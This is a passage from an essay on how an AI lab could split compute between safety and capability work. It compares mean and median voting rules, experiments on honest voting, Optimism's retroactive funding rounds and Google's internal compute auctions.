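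The executives could prevent this strategic voting by announcing before the vote that safety will get at most 7 blocks. Like any fixed maximum, this would keep the rule truthful, and honest ballots would give safety 7 blocks. But the announcement has to bind the executives. If they can still reject a result of 7, members will again vote with the rejection in mind.

If the executives treat the ballots as a survey and move towards the average vote, members have the same reasons to exaggerate as under a mean rule, even if the ballot form describes a median rule.

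An organisation can also stop holding votes. Optimism once had its voters choose among formulas for measuring how useful projects had been. Many said they had picked the formula under which their favourite projects did best, and Optimism withdrew that vote (*Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*). Optimism then paused the funding programme for at least a year and announced a proposal to put some or all of the roughly 775 million OP reserved for it to other uses (*Guide to Season 9*, 2026). In June 2026, the foundation behind Optimism suspended the voters' chamber indefinitely, citing low and falling participation among its reasons (*Governance Update #12*).

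If members of a lab expect executives to cancel future votes after an unwelcome result, they have the same reason as the member who reported 6 to moderate their ballots. Executives may also accept a result but not deliver the compute, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

### Whether people vote honestly under truthful rules

People often misreport what they want even when honesty is their best strategy. The procedure that matches American medical graduates to training hospitals is designed to make it safe for them to rank the hospitals honestly. In 2018 Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek published an experiment with 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the match. In a similar task with money at stake, 23% of them misrepresented their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found a similar problem in admissions to graduate psychology programmes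 in Israel, where some applicants ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding.

One possible reason is that people can't easily see why honesty is safe. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter standard called obvious strategyproofness. It requires that, at the point where a lie would first differ from honest play, the worst result that can follow from honesty is at least as good as the best result that can follow from the lie. People in his experiments made fewer mistakes under procedures that met this standard.

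Taking the median of paper ballots is not obviously strategy-proof, because the worst result of voting honestly can be worse than the best result of lying. A member who wants 8 safety blocks and votes for 8 could still end up with 0 if enough colleagues vote for 0, while a vote for 16 could produce exactly 8 if colleagues vote in the right way. Honesty is never worse than the lie for any one set of colleagues' ballots, but a member has to compare the two case by case to see this.

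A different procedure does meet the standard. The chair starts at 0 safety blocks and counts upwards until somebody says "stop". Members who want 8 can see that every earlier number is worse for them, so they have no reason to stop the count early. Stopping at 8 gives them what they want. But this procedure always adopts the lowest ideal, which for the committee of five is 2, so anyone who wants little safety work can overrule everyone else. If the chair waits until three people say "stop", the result is the plain median, but honesty is no longer obviously best. A member who wants 8 and honestly stays silent at 5 might see the count run to 20, but saying "stop" at 5 might lead to a result of exactly 8.

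Puppe and Rollmann tested budget votes directly in their Karlsruhe experiment. They compared the mean with a median rule, which took the median vote for each project and scaled these medians to fit the budget. Half of the 120 participants voted under each rule. Each group of five voted for five rounds without knowing one another's ideals and for three rounds knowing them, and did this with three different sets of ideals.

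This rule isn't truthful. In one set of ideals, a participant wanted (20, 20, 60), and honest ballots gave (12.5, 12.5, 75). That participant could have got exactly what they wanted by reporting (35, 35, 30). Nobody in that role, or in a similar role in another set of ideals, found the lie that would have helped them.

| | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | 6% | 19% |
| Rounds with the same result as honest voting | 0% | 14% |
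| Average payoff per round, in experimental units | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Rounds with a Pareto optimal result, ideals known | 65% | 89% |

Honest ballots were three times as common under the scaled median, but four out of five ballots were still dishonest. Most of the dishonest ballots weren't attempts to exploit the rule. About 60% of all ballots were the best possible reply to honest voting by the others, because many participants could change their ballots without affecting the result. Participants whose ballots decided the result were honest in 30% of cases, compared with 16% for the others. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the rest of the group.

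A lie that makes no difference on its own can still change the result if several people lie. Honest ballots also became less common in later rounds, so practice didn't help. Puppe and Rollmann add that an earlier experiment by Block found the same kind of needless lying with only two projects, where the median rule is truthful. A lab that adopts a truthful rule should therefore not assume that every ballot is a sincere opinion.

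The experiment still gives some support to median rules, because participants earned more under the scaled median than under the mean. But the experiment assigned them their ideals, while researchers voting on compute would have to work out their own.

### Optimism's funding rounds

Optimism's rounds show how people behave when they actually divide large sums. The rule, the number of projects and the information that voters had all changed repeatedly.

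| Round | How the votes determined funding | Projects | OP tokens on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quadratic voting | 76 | |
| 2 (2023) | Mean | 195 | 10 million |
| 3 (2023) | Median, with at least 17 votes per project | 643 | 30 million |
| 4 (2024) | Votes on measures of usefulness | About 230 | 10 million |

In Optimism's second funding round, 69 of 71 badge-holders voted, and all 195 projects received tokens. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) attributes the funding of every project to the small number of voters, since even a small vote from one of them could give a project a significant sum. Optimism reports that the median project received 22,825 OP and the top tenth more than 140,000 each.

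The median caused unexpected trouble in the third round because it counted only the voters who entered a number for a project. Leaving a project blank had no effect on its median, but entering zero or a small sum could lower it. Cervone (2024), in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, analysed 21,813 anonymous votes from the round. One project, Immunefi, received 52 votes, six of them zeros, and had a median of 130,000 OP. Without one of those zeros, its median would have been 165,000 OP.

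The average badge-holder voted on about 200 projects. Many gave small sums to projects they mildly liked, without necessarily realising that this could reduce those projects' funding. Yu and colleagues show that a mean that leaves out blanks has the same weakness. If four voters support a project and a fifth enters an amount close to zero, the project's mean falls by about a fifth. Counting every blank as zero fixes this for the mean. The standard model of budget aggregation avoids the problem because every ballot names an amount for every use and adds up to the whole budget, and a lab's ballot form should require both.

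The minimum of 17 votes encouraged lobbying. In *RetroPGF 3*, Cuesta Cañada (2024) reports that applicants who feared missing it contacted badge-holders in large numbers. In a small, unrepresentative poll, badge-holders said they had each received more than 15 private messages. Voters also complained that the median rule was counterintuitive and that they had too many projects to judge. The median badge-holder spent 16 hours on the round.

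The fourth round asked voters to choose and weight measures of usefulness, such as the fees a project generated, instead of judging each project. Voting took about two hours on average. Some voters apparently didn't understand the consequences of choosing measures on a logarithmic scale, which narrows the gap between large and small projects. A committee dividing compute among three or four uses would have a much easier task, though it might find moving phantoms just as hard to understand.

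Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. It adds that voters reveal their true opinions only after they see the result. In the fifth round, which separated experts from other voters, about 80% of survey respondents preferred the experts' allocation after seeing both. If staff at a lab are similarly unsure, they may not have a definite ideal split to report. A trial vote could help them form one, provided they know the result won't count.

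None of the first four rounds used a truthful rule. Briman and colleagues recommend that Optimism adopt the utilitarian rule, which they tested on simulated ballots that each mixed a shared opinion with an individual one. It resisted bribery and random errors better than the rules Optimism had used. Its advantage over the median rules was often modest, and the differences in inequality and in closeness to the shared opinion were mostly too small to be statistically significant. The simulations didn't test whether real badge-holders would have understood the rule or voted honestly under it. Nobody can determine this from the actual rounds either, because the voters' true preferences are unknown.

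### An internal market for compute

A lab could also let teams buy compute from each other or from the lab. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google tried this for its own data centres. Teams bid for quotas, which were bundles of computing resources for long-term use. A program simulated a clock auction, in which prices rise until teams no longer ask for more than is available. Every buyer of a given resource paid the same price. Google set higher minimum prices for resources that were already heavily used, which steered bids towards idle machines. It held the auctions regularly so that teams could adapt their plans to the prices.

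A market like this can handle details that a vote on three or four uses can't. A safety team whose software runs only on Nvidia chips could pay extra for them, while a more flexible team bought whatever was cheap. But someone first has to decide how much each team can spend. Suppose a lab hands out 1,000 credits for 20 equal blocks, with 400 going to safety teams and 600 to capability teams. If both sides spend everything, a block costs 50 credits and the safety teams get 8 blocks. That is 40% of the compute, the same as their share of the credits, so the lab could have voted on that split instead.

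Teams can also gain by misstating what they want in such a market. Suppose the minimum price is 10 credits a block. The safety team wants 8 blocks but will give one up once the price reaches 30. The capability team wants 13 blocks and values each at 50 credits. If both bid honestly, they ask for 21 blocks, one more than is available, so the price rises to 30 and the capability team gains 13 × (50 − 30) = 260 credits. If the capability team asks for only 12 blocks, the price stays at 10 and it gains 12 × (50 − 10) = 480 credits, assuming it can use the credits it saves. Small teams have little power to do this, but a lab with one very large training team would have to expect it.

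Computing markets had a poor record before Google's trial. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, observed that researchers revived the idea every few years but it did not catch on in practice. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* reports on two working auctions for shared research machines, where some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of bidding. Its remedy was to let them buy immediately at a higher price. Safety researchers planning a long experiment might want the same certainty. A quarterly vote with a binding result would give them that without the higher price.
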